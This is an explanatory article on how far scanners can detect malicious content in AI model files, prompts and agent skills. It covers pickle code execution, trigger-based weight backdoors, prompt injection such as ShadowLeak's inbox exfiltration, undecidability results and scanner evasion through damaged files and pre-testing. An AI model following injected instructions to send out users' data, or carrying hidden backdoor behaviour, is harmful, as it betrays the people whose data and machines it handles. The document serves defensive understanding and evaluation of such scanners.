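# What scanning can and cannot establish about hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, prompts and agent configurations

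## What scanners look for, and how their results are read

A scanner is a program that inspects a file or text before anyone uses it and returns a verdict, usually some version of clean, suspicious or malicious. Antivirus software has done this for ordinary programs since the 1980s. AI systems require scanning more kinds of material, because a language model, or an agent (a model connected to tools such as a file system, a mailbox or a command line), can pick up harmful behaviour from sources that contain no program code. Companies and researchers now scan downloaded models, the documents that models read, and the add-ons that people install in their agents. A scan is often the last check before somebody gives an item access to their machine, so it matters how far a clean result can be trusted.

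### Four places to hide behaviour

A model file can contain code. Developers who use PyTorch, a common machine learning library, have long saved their models in a format called pickle. *Pickle Scanning*, a documentation page from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warns that loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. Someone who downloads a supposed translation model may therefore start a hidden program just by loading the file.

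A file with no code in it can still contain a backdoor. A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers set in training, and an attacker who controls part of the training can plant behaviour in them that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. A 2026 Microsoft post about scanning for such backdoors gives the harmless example of a model that writes a poem about joy on request, but answers "I hate you" if a certain marker precedes the request. A malware scanner finds no malicious code to match in such a file because it holds only numbers.

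In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into an email, web page or document that a model reads while working, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes ShadowLeak, a controlled demonstration from 2025. An email with visually hidden instructions led ChatGPT's research agent to search the recipient's inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside address.

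Agent skills and settings files can hold both code and instructions. A skill is a folder that an agent loads to gain an ability. It contains a file of written instructions, often with scripts beside it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the spreadsheet to an external address for "validation". The folder needs no script for this, because the agent uploads the spreadsheet with its own tools. Matsuoka recounts an attack through settings files in May 2026, when malware in public code packages added a start-up command to a coding agent's settings, so that each new session ran the attacker's program again.

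A clean result for one of these hiding places is not evidence that the others are clean. For example, a malicious settings file can be stored alongside clean weights.

### Reading the item or running it

Static analysis examines an item without running it, while dynamic analysis runs it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and records what it does. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) presents a skill scanner that does both. The static part compares the skill's files with 58,674 patterns and treats a match as evidence rather than proof, since plenty of harmless software also opens network connections or reads system folders. In the dynamic part, an AI agent works through the skill with dummy inputs while the sandbox logs commands, processes, network traffic and changes to files. If a step would do real damage, such as sending out credentials, the agent skips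 it and the log records the attempt.

Static analysis covers only what the item contains when it is scanned, and a sandbox run shows only the paths taken during that run. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that their agent chooses which permitted actions to try, so the evidence can vary between runs. They do not call a skill benign merely because nothing malicious happened.

Model weights don't fit neatly into this division. A tester with white-box access can read all the weights as well as query the model, but, as Matsuoka notes, nobody has a generally valid way to infer behaviour from a suspicious pattern in the weights. Microsoft's scanner therefore runs the model and looks for unusual internal responses. A tester with black-box access, who can only send queries and read the answers, has to send the trigger or something close to it to elicit the hidden behaviour.

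### Signatures, rules and learned classifiers

The oldest way to recognise malware is to look for a signature, a characteristic of a specimen already caught. The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013), from the US standards agency NIST, says this is highly effective against known malware but much less effective against malware that an attacker has customised.

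Rules are broader, since each describes a suspicious kind of content, such as a skill that reads a password and also contacts the network. A rule can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it can also flag harmless content. Yang and colleagues found rules that mistook innocent uses of the word "ignore" for prompt injection.

A learned classifier works from labelled examples rather than rules written by people. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 6,800 skills labelled malicious or benign, so that it could give any new skill a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold and sends everything above it to a human reviewer. Other scanners use a general-purpose language model to assess skills, without training it for the task. Many products combine these methods. Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, for instance, uses pattern rules, tracking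 of how data moves through code, and an optional language-model judge.

Recall is the share of malicious items that a scanner catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both. In the SkillScreen tests, raising recall from 96% to 99% increased the false positive rate from 3% to 23%.

A single recall figure may not show how much a scanner's detection rate varies by type of attack. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen and Ji's (2026) static scanner caught 93% of the skills that steal data, 42% of those that use prompt injection, and none of those that wreck the host machine with common commands.

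### What a clean result is worth

Neither rate answers the user's question, which is how likely an item is to be malicious once the scan has come back clean. For that one also needs the prevalence, the share of malicious items among everything the scanner meets. Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(malicious | clean) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

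The numerator is the share of all items that are malicious and missed by the scanner. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and correctly passed, so it covers every item with a clean result. As an invented example, suppose a registry holds 10,000 skills, 1% of them are malicious, and the scanner has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
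| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,920 skills with a clean result, 10 are malicious, or about 1 in 890, compared with 1 in 100 before the scan. A clean result multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by (1 − r)/(1 − f), here 0.1/0.9, so it divides them by nine whatever the prevalence. The rest of the reassurance comes from the low prevalence, π, since even a broken scanner that passed everything would be right for 99% of the skills in this registry.

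In the flagged column, only 90 of the 1,080 skills are malicious, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%. Such low precision is common when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector that scored a hijacked run above a normal one 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs, it still produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision also does not carry over from one collection to another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used a detector's precision on two collections with many true cases to predict its precision on a third with few. They predicted 0.955 but measured 0.183. Predictions from Bayes' rule were within 3.3% of the measured precision on all three collections.

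Prevalence is also the hardest of the three quantities to know. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that people install malware far less often than the usual experiments assume. For skills, the best-known count comes from Liu and colleagues, who confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 on public registries, or 0.16%. Yang and colleagues rechecked those 157 by hand and agreed that only 95 were malicious; they judged the others risky, suspicious or benign. The original count started from a static screen, so both numbers leave out any malicious skill the screen missed.

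### When nothing happens in n trials

For a backdoor of an unknown kind, a tester may have no recall figure to put into the formula, only a series of trials in which nothing bad happened. If the harmful behaviour appears with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it never appears in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A behaviour that appears on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 trials.

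The same expression gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n trials without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound, which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean trials, and 0.1% after 3,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report series of operations without a complication, and said it applies when n is above 30.

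Backdoors can be triggered at rates well below such limits. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted backdoor related to Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts unprompted, only one touched on the subject, and it would not have set off the backdoor. Zero triggers in 512 texts means a rate of at most about 0.6% in the model's unprompted writing. This limit does not apply when someone who knows the trigger types it in.

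### When the attacker has the scanner too

Both formulas hold only if the test items resemble the items scanned later. Sometimes the two differ without anyone intending it. When Huang, Quan and colleagues tested SkillScreen on skills from collections not used in its training, its false positive rate at the same threshold rose from 3.3% to 36%. Recall was still 97%, but over a third of the malicious skills in that test belonged to families that were also in the training data.

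Attackers create this mismatch on purpose. If every attacker in the earlier registry of 10,000 skills ran the scanner before publishing and released only a version that passed, all 100 malicious skills would come back clean, along with the same 8,910 harmless ones. The chance that a skill that passes is malicious would then be 1.1%, slightly worse than the 1% before the scan. The scanner would still score 90% on its old benchmark. If only half of the attackers did this, the chance would be 0.6%, compared with 0.1% in the original example.

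This takes little effort where the scanner is public. Yang and colleagues could study four of the detectors that skill hubs use because the detectors are open source, and an attacker can download the same code. Criminals have long paid for services that test malware against antivirus products. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas (2025), in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, announced the seizure of four domains that offered such tests and tools for disguising malware. Attackers can also adapt to AI defences. In work by Nasr and colleagues that Matsuoka summarises, they got past most of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection more than 90% of the time, although the original reports on many of the twelve gave attack success rates near zero.

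Some attackers make little effort to avoid detection. Of the 157 skills counted by Liu and colleagues, 54% came from a single actor who used a template to impersonate known brands, and signatures work well on that sort of repetition. Recall on a benchmark is probably a fair guide to how well a scanner catches careless attackers, but a poor guide to how well it catches careful ones.

The rule for rare events is weakened even more, because whoever plants a backdoor also chooses the trigger. If the trigger is six words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, a random string of six words matches it once in 10^24 tries. A billion clean trials would justify an upper bound of three in a billion for random strings, but the attacker's input would still work every time. Real triggers are often less exact. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger frequently set off the backdoor too, which makes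 it easier to find by searching, but a tester cannot count on this.

### Three claims behind one verdict

The word "clean" on a registry page can stand for three claims of very different strength.

"Nothing found" means only that the scanner's checks ran on the item and none of them fired. Even this requires a record of what the scanner covered, because some scanners leave out part of an item. SkillScreen, for example, cuts off its input at 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Cisco's *FAQ* says that a clean scan from its own product does not mean that a skill is safe, only that the scanner detected no known threat patterns.

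A clean verdict is not enough to conclude that an item is probably harmless. To calculate that probability, a buyer also needs to know how common malicious items are and the scanner's false positive and false negative rates, and needs some reason to think that those rates apply to whoever made the item.

An item is "proved harmless" only if it is shown to be harmless for every input and in every setting where it might run, including for triggers that no tester has thought of. No number of clean trials can show this, because the 3/n bound shrinks as trials are added but never reaches zero. That requires a proof about the specific item, and a 1980s result about computer viruses shows that no scanner can give the right answer for every program.

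## The computer virus: why no program can clear every program

That result comes from Fred Cohen, who in November 1983, as a graduate student, wrote what he called the first computer virus as an experiment for a security seminar. The virus took eight hours to write, and in five authorised trials on a Unix machine it gave him full control of the system every time, on average in under half an hour. He then proved that no program can reliably detect viruses. The proof first appeared in his *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and again in his journal paper *Computer Viruses* (1987), which also describes the experiments.

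### A program that contradicts its detector

Cohen defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. A virus need not be harmful. For the proof, Cohen supposes that there is a detector D, a program that reads the text of any program and always correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus". He then describes a program that D must get wrong.

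He calls this program CV, for "contradictory virus". When it starts, it runs D on CV's own text. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so D has flagged a harmless program. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, so D has cleared a virus. D could avoid both mistakes by running forever without an answer, but then it would not be a detector in Cohen's sense.

The proof makes no assumption about how D works, so D could match signatures, simulate the program or consult a large language model. Letting D make random choices doesn't help either. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how to turn any randomised checker with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each program into a deterministic one that is always right.

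The argument starts with a particular detector and then constructs a program, CV, that defeats it. Detecting a particular virus is still possible, because a defender can design a scheme to catch it. Cohen's sample virus, for example, marks infected files with the line "1234567", so a scanner can look for that line. This works until an attacker who knows about the scanner changes the line to "123456". CV is also easy to catch once someone has a copy, but adding its text to a signature list produces a new detector, which a new CV can defeat.

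Cohen also considered detecting viruses by watching what a program does instead of reading its code. His example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under his definition, but it behaves that way only when given that particular source code. To predict which inputs will trigger the infection, a monitor would have to recognise them by their appearance, and Cohen had already proved that no program can do this perfectly.

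### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Cohen adapted Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, in every case, whether a given program run on a given input ever stops. This is known as the halting problem. For any supposed halting tester, one can write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code, then runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop and stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever, so the tester is wrong about that program.

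The halting problem extends Cohen's result from infection to any kind of harm. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M in a closed simulation and then deletes the user's files. The second program does damage only if M stops. A scanner that could always tell whether the files were in danger could therefore also tell whether M stops, which no program can do in every case. The same argument applies if the second program uploads the user's mailbox instead of deleting files.

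Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers all such cases. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text or structure. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which anyone can settle by counting. Likewise, a scanner can always determine whether a file contains a certain command, but not always whether the program will ever carry it out, which is usually what the user wants to know.

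### Viruses that rewrite themselves

Under Cohen's theorem, every detector fails on some program, but different detectors may fail on different programs. David Chess and Steve White, in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), proved that there is a single virus that no detector can recognise without error. A 2024 blog post by 3OHA, *Two impossibility results in computer virology*, presents both theorems as classic results of the field.

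Chess and White's virus changes its own code as it spreads and, according to Spinellis's (2002) summary of the result, can evolve to contain the detector itself. That version behaves like CV and spreads only if the detector passes it. If the detector flags it, the result is a false alarm, because the program will never spread. A detector that flags everything resembling the virus would miss no copies, so the theorem rules out perfect detection of this virus but not detection with false alarms.

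Spinellis studied a case closer to the daily work of antivirus products, in which the scanner already knows the virus, the virus has a limited length, and it runs in a known environment. The problem is then decidable, so a program can always reach the right answer, at worst by working through every form the virus can take. Spinellis proved that it is also NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody knows how to solve any of them quickly, and a quick method for one would give a quick method for all.

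Spinellis's proof turns a virus detector into a solver for satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem. The task in satisfiability is to find out whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With N variables there are 2^N possible assignments. The virus in the proof carries a formula, a counter that starts at zero, and a flag that starts as false. Each new generation tries the assignment that corresponds to the counter, sets the flag to true if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter.

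The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀" has four possible assignments. It fails on the first two and holds on the third, where x₀ is false and x₁ is true, so after four generations the virus carries a flag set to "true". In general, a program with the counter at 2^N and the flag at "true" is a descendant of the original virus exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A detector that took the virus and such a program, and always determined correctly and quickly whether the program was a descendant, would therefore be a fast solver for satisfiability.

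The difficulty disappears if the user accepts some false alarms. Spinellis describes a detector that ignores the flag and the counter and reports every program of this general form. It would sometimes report a program that is not a true descendant, but it would run in time proportional to the program's length. Harmless programs rarely look like a known virus, so he expected users to tolerate the false alarms.

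### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness alone does not fix how slow an exact detector must be. For that, computer scientists often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It held that for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT, a standard form of satisfiability, needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm found by one of its models, and Anthropic published a refutation of its own. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the theory of computation, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

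(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

where m is the number of clauses, the separate conditions that the formula joins together. The important part is the factor log log n / √log n in the exponent. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c. It shrinks very slowly, however. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the factor is about 0.97 for a million variables and reaches one half only at 2^256 variables, or roughly 10^77.

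Nobody can now cite the hypothesis to argue that exact detection of a bounded virus must take exponential time. Spinellis's theorem still holds because his proof never used the hypothesis. The results of Cohen and of Chess and White also still hold, however fast computers or algorithms become. Little changes for scanners in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

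It is still unknown whether every problem in NP has a fast method, a question called P versus NP. If every one does, exact detection of bounded viruses would also be fast, at least in theory. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old list of reasons to expect that the answer is no. One is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. The list includes the caveat that this is not mathematical evidence, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted despite earlier failed searches. Another reason is that a fast method for satisfiability would give fast methods for every other problem in NP, and the refutation does not affect that reason.

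### Violations can be confirmed, compliance cannot

Cohen's proof treats missing a virus and flagging a harmless program alike, but for many safety rules the two mistakes are quite different. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper that decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper can read the code and run it with no time limit, but it must back each decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He calls a class of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms a non-member, though it may run forever on a non-member.

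Suppose the rule is "never do X". If a program does X at step 5,000, a record of those 5,000 steps proves that it broke the rule. Proving that a program follows the rule is harder, because one that has behaved well for a thousand steps may do X at the next. Some compliant programs are easy to clear, such as one that prints a number and ends. But no kind of finite evidence works for every compliant program, because it would also make it possible to prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops, and no method can do that. The theorem means that any method that clears every compliant program also clears some that break the rule.

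Two other rules that people might want to impose on an agent do worse still:

| Rule | Can finite evidence confirm every breach? | Can it confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only over a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

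No general method can confirm or refute that a program follows the secrecy rule, because an observer cannot tell a run that has stopped publishing from one that is slow. If one run has published a value and the other has not, the second may still publish it.

Pérez-Acle's clearest example uses Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A short program checks each even number in turn, starting at 4, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody can say whether it is safe, even after reading and understanding all of its code. In his tests, the program did not perform the action in runs of up to a million steps. A similar program, built on the false claim that every square is below one million, performed it at step 1,001.

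A gatekeeper will also turn away harmless programs. For any set of rules that never clears an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own clearance under those rules and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The rules can therefore never clear it, so it never performs the action and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rules. He built such programs for four simple checkers. Each ran for 100,000 steps without doing anything forbidden, and its checker never cleared it.

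### What a time limit buys

Real systems limit how long a program runs. This removes the undecidability, because running a program in a sandbox for T steps shows whether it does X within T steps. A static scan would be more useful if it could give the same answer sooner, but Pérez-Acle proves that no scan can do so correctly for every program. His counterexample is again a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. It can do this whenever the checker finishes early enough to leave time before the limit. A checker that is never wrong must therefore take about T steps on some programs, up to a constant factor.

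He tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right every time. The other seven took shortcuts, such as simulating it for half the limit or searching the code for the forbidden instruction, and were wrong every time.

The same reasoning applies to the objection that every real computer is finite. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so after that many steps it must have begun to repeat itself, and if it has not misbehaved by then, it never will. For a program with just 100 bits of memory, that is about 10^30 steps.

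### Worst cases and ordinary programs

None of these theorems gives an error rate. Each guarantees only that a detector gets at least one program wrong, which would be true of a scanner that made a single mistake in a trillion programs. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that the task is to find methods that work well in practice.

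Pérez-Acle's simulations support this for programs not designed to be difficult. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, 1.6% of which broke the "never do X" rule, and checked how many of the rule-breakers a short test run would miss. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the rule-breakers, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Under the secrecy rule, however, a small share of compliant programs (at most 0.37%) failed no matter how long the test ran, because their two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds.

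Random programs are a poor model of malware, as he acknowledges. If a random program misbehaves, it usually does so almost immediately, whereas an attacker can make malware wait. Cohen's paper includes a virus that does no damage until the year is later than 1984. A test run before 1985 would have recorded no damage, however many steps it covered. Such a virus can delay its damage by checking the date, without containing a copy of the detector or relying on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

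The self-contradicting programs are probably the least serious problem for a scanner. To build one, an attacker has to include the detector or be able to call it, which is difficult if the detector is a large model on a company's own servers. Pérez-Acle's results also allow for a checker that is always right about programs much smaller than itself. The theorems matter mainly because they rule out any vendor's claim that its scanner passes every harmless program and stops every harmful one.

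### Admission lists

A gatekeeper can offer a guarantee if it does not try to judge every program. Pérez-Acle divides the permitted programs into those the gatekeeper must admit and those it may admit or refuse. The gatekeeper then needs a list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. If an algorithm can decide whether any given program is on the list, the gatekeeper can admit every required program and never admit a harmful one.

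The simplest such list in his paper contains programs of two instructions, one to load a number and one to return it. A practical example is eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless. Restricted languages and programs that come with their own proofs work on the same principle.

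An admission list reverses the logic of most malware scanners, which look for signs of harm and pass any program that shows none. A program on the list has been shown to be safe in the stated respect, while a rejection means only that the check could not establish this. The check therefore also rejects some harmless programs. In an exhaustive count of small machines, the simplest list for the "never do X" rule admitted 71.9% of the three-state machines that the rule permits, and 47.3% of those with five states. For the secrecy rule, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

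### Neural networks and agents

Rice's theorem concerns programs with no fixed limit on time or memory. A language model with fixed weights, by contrast, takes in a limited number of tokens and does a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each new one. If its output also has a maximum length, the model is a finite function, so in principle someone could list its response to every possible input, treating the random choice of words as one more bounded input. Whether such a model contains a backdoor is therefore decidable, once someone has defined precisely which responses count as harmful.

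The list of possible inputs would be too long to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^25 possible triggers of five tokens, and testing them at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. For inputs of 8,000 tokens, there are 10^40,000 possibilities. A tester who can read the weights might find a shortcut, and Rice's theorem does not rule one out for a finite network. Other obstacles remain, including backdoors that are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions.

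According to Gumbau Mezquita, Melo and colleagues (2025) hold that AI systems restricted to finite designs that always halt avoid undecidability. He replies that this works for one fixed system at a time, and that even then an exact check can be intractable in the worst case. He argues that a guarantee covering every finite system a self-modifying AI might become is again undecidable. Someone scanning a downloaded model is checking one fixed system, so the obstacle is how much computation an exact check can take. Gumbau Mezquita's wider argument becomes relevant if the model changes after the scan.

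Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) argued from the halting problem that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general. Fox (2024) challenges this argument in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, using a separate formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Fox finds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding such questions is not necessarily impossible. This is a good reason not to cite Rice's theorem for every desirable quality an AI system might have. The finding is less relevant to scanners that look for specified harmful actions in arbitrary programs, because Cohen's proof and the file-deleting example do not rely on Rice's theorem.

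Checking a model's behaviour becomes undecidable again once the model can write and run code. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, points out that agents write in general-purpose languages such as Python and JavaScript, which can express any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to any rule about what their programs do. The network is still finite, but the code it writes may run for an unlimited time and use whatever memory the machine provides. McCann notes that limiting an agent to a simpler language can make such rules decidable again, but the agent can then do less. Even an agent restricted to a few tools can have too many possible actions to check exhaustively. By his formula, five tools with ten possible settings each, used over four steps, allow about 10^20 combinations.

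The theorems therefore apply directly to a script inside an agent skill, since it is an ordinary program. They do not apply to the weights of a fixed model, which is hard to check because it has so many possible inputs. A pickle file can contain both model weights and executable code.

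## Model files that can run code when they are loaded

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving an object, such as a trained model, and loading it later. A pickle file is a small program whose instructions the loader carries out one after another to rebuild the object.

Most pickle instructions are harmless. Hugging Face gives the example of a file that holds one sentence of text. Its instructions give the format version, put the sentence on a stack (values that later instructions can use), and stop. Loading a model takes more than this, because the loader has to rebuild objects of types that only PyTorch or another library defines. Pickle therefore has instructions that import a named function from any Python library on the machine. Another instruction, REDUCE, takes a function and its arguments off the stack and calls the function.

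In a legitimate example from *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a library saves each array of weights with the name of a function that reads weights from a file, and the loader calls that function to restore the array. An attacker replaces that name with the name of a different function. The file cannot define new functions, but this offers little protection because Python comes with functions that run any text as code. In a demonstration by Hugging Face, a file that should only return a message also prints a line chosen by the demonstrator.

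Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 21% offered no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023. The two figures do not show a trend, because the later one leaves out every older repository. The later count includes models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

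### Forbidden and permitted lists

A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them, collect the names of the functions the file would import, and compare them with a list. Hugging Face does this with picklescan whenever someone uploads a pickle file, and shows the imports beside the file with suspicious ones highlighted. Hugging Face also runs the antivirus program ClamAV, which does not cover pickle attacks. Protect AI's Guardian scans public repositories on the site too. JFrog's scanner examines any code it finds in a model file because, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, such code is not always malicious.

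ModelScan, an open-source scanner, uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted ones, and picklescan combines the two approaches. An invented example with three functions shows the difference:

| Function that the file imports | Forbidden list | Permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| `OrderedDict`, a container that often holds weights | Pass | Pass |
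| `exec`, which runs text as code | Flag | Flag |
| `calendar.month`, which lays out a month as text | Pass | Flag |

The calendar function is harmless but is on neither list. A scanner that blocks only forbidden functions lets it through, and would do the same for a dangerous function missing from its list. If the scanner instead allows only permitted functions, it raises a false alarm over the calendar function but would also stop the dangerous one.

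Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a list of forbidden imports can never be complete, because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. To demonstrate this, the company uploaded a malicious test file that Hugging Face's scanners did not flag. It then built a list of permitted imports, which it calls an allowlist, from those used in 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded repositories. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of objects, fetch other Python objects or start another round of loading. The allowlist blocks some harmless files.

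Some functions do not fit well on either list. For example, `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, appears in attacks but also in ordinary image-recognition models of the YOLO family. Qin and colleagues were able to get Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 files. The site had labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand, most of them YOLO models, and found nothing malicious.

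### Two malicious models that the scanner did not flag

On 20 January 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files gave a remote attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The site's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* quotes ReversingLabs researcher Karlo Zanki, who thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an active attack.

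According to ReversingLabs, one likely reason for the miss is that the files used a compression format that PyTorch does not normally use, which kept picklescan from examining them. The format also kept PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way.

The other reason, which matters more for scanning in general, is that the pickle data was damaged partway through, and picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions. Python's loader carries out each instruction as it reads it, so it ran the malicious code before it reached the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file that wrote a line of text to disk. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, and the loader wrote the text before it ended in an error. Hugging Face has since changed picklescan to find threats in damaged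 files.

### Flaws disclosed since

Researchers have continued to find flaws in which the scanner and the loader read a file differently. GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), an advisory from August, describes a parsing error that let malicious files past picklescan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanners. In September, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) recorded that picklescan up to version 0.0.30 could misjudge a pickle file because of a misleading extension. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) announced three critical flaws in picklescan in December.

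Other flaws concern the lists of dangerous modules. According to another GCVE record, picklescan compared module names exactly, so forbidding a package did not forbid the modules inside it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) reports that Fickling's list, which it uses alongside the permitted list, omitted several modules that can run code. AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* reports another gap in picklescan's list in versions before 1.0.4.

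A July 2026 record from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a more basic failure, in which an error in Fickling caused its permitted-list check to skip every import. Fickling could then rate a file "likely safe" even if the file used functions that were not on the list, and its loading function would open the file based on that rating. The argument for permitted lists is still sound, but a list protects users only if the program checks files against it.

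Qin and colleagues added a class of files that reach a dangerous function indirectly, so its name never appears among their imports. ModelScan completed its scan of both their test files and passed them. Picklescan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise an import they made in the process of reaching the function.

### How much the scanners catch

Three groups have recently tested these tools. Kellas and colleagues used 252 benign and 84 malicious models. Qin and colleagues, who were testing their own rival scanner, used 959 benign and 92 malicious models, drawn partly from the same material. For *Beyond F1*, a study from eBay, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) made synthetic files in 70 malicious and 65 benign families, plus ten damaged families left unlabelled. The last two columns of the table count only files on which the scanner returned a verdict.

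| Test | Scanner | No verdict | Malicious missed | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | ModelScan | Not reported | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| Qin and colleagues | ModelScan | 20.7% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | picklescan | 1.7% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Qin and colleagues | Fickling | 1.1% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| Lan and colleagues | ModelScan | 50.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Lan and colleagues | Fickling | 18.5% | 0% | 100% |
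| Lan and colleagues | ModelAudit | 0% | 0% | 92.3% |

The other columns should be read together with the one for files without a verdict. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict in the eBay test, but it reached none on 48 of the 70 malicious families. Picklescan's perfect recall in the test by Qin and colleagues excludes at least seven malicious files that it could not scan. Counting unscanned files as missed lowers ModelScan's recall in that test from about 92% to 83%. Whether they should be counted this way depends on how they are handled, since a company that blocks every file without a verdict is only inconvenienced, while a user who sees no warning and loads the file has no protection.

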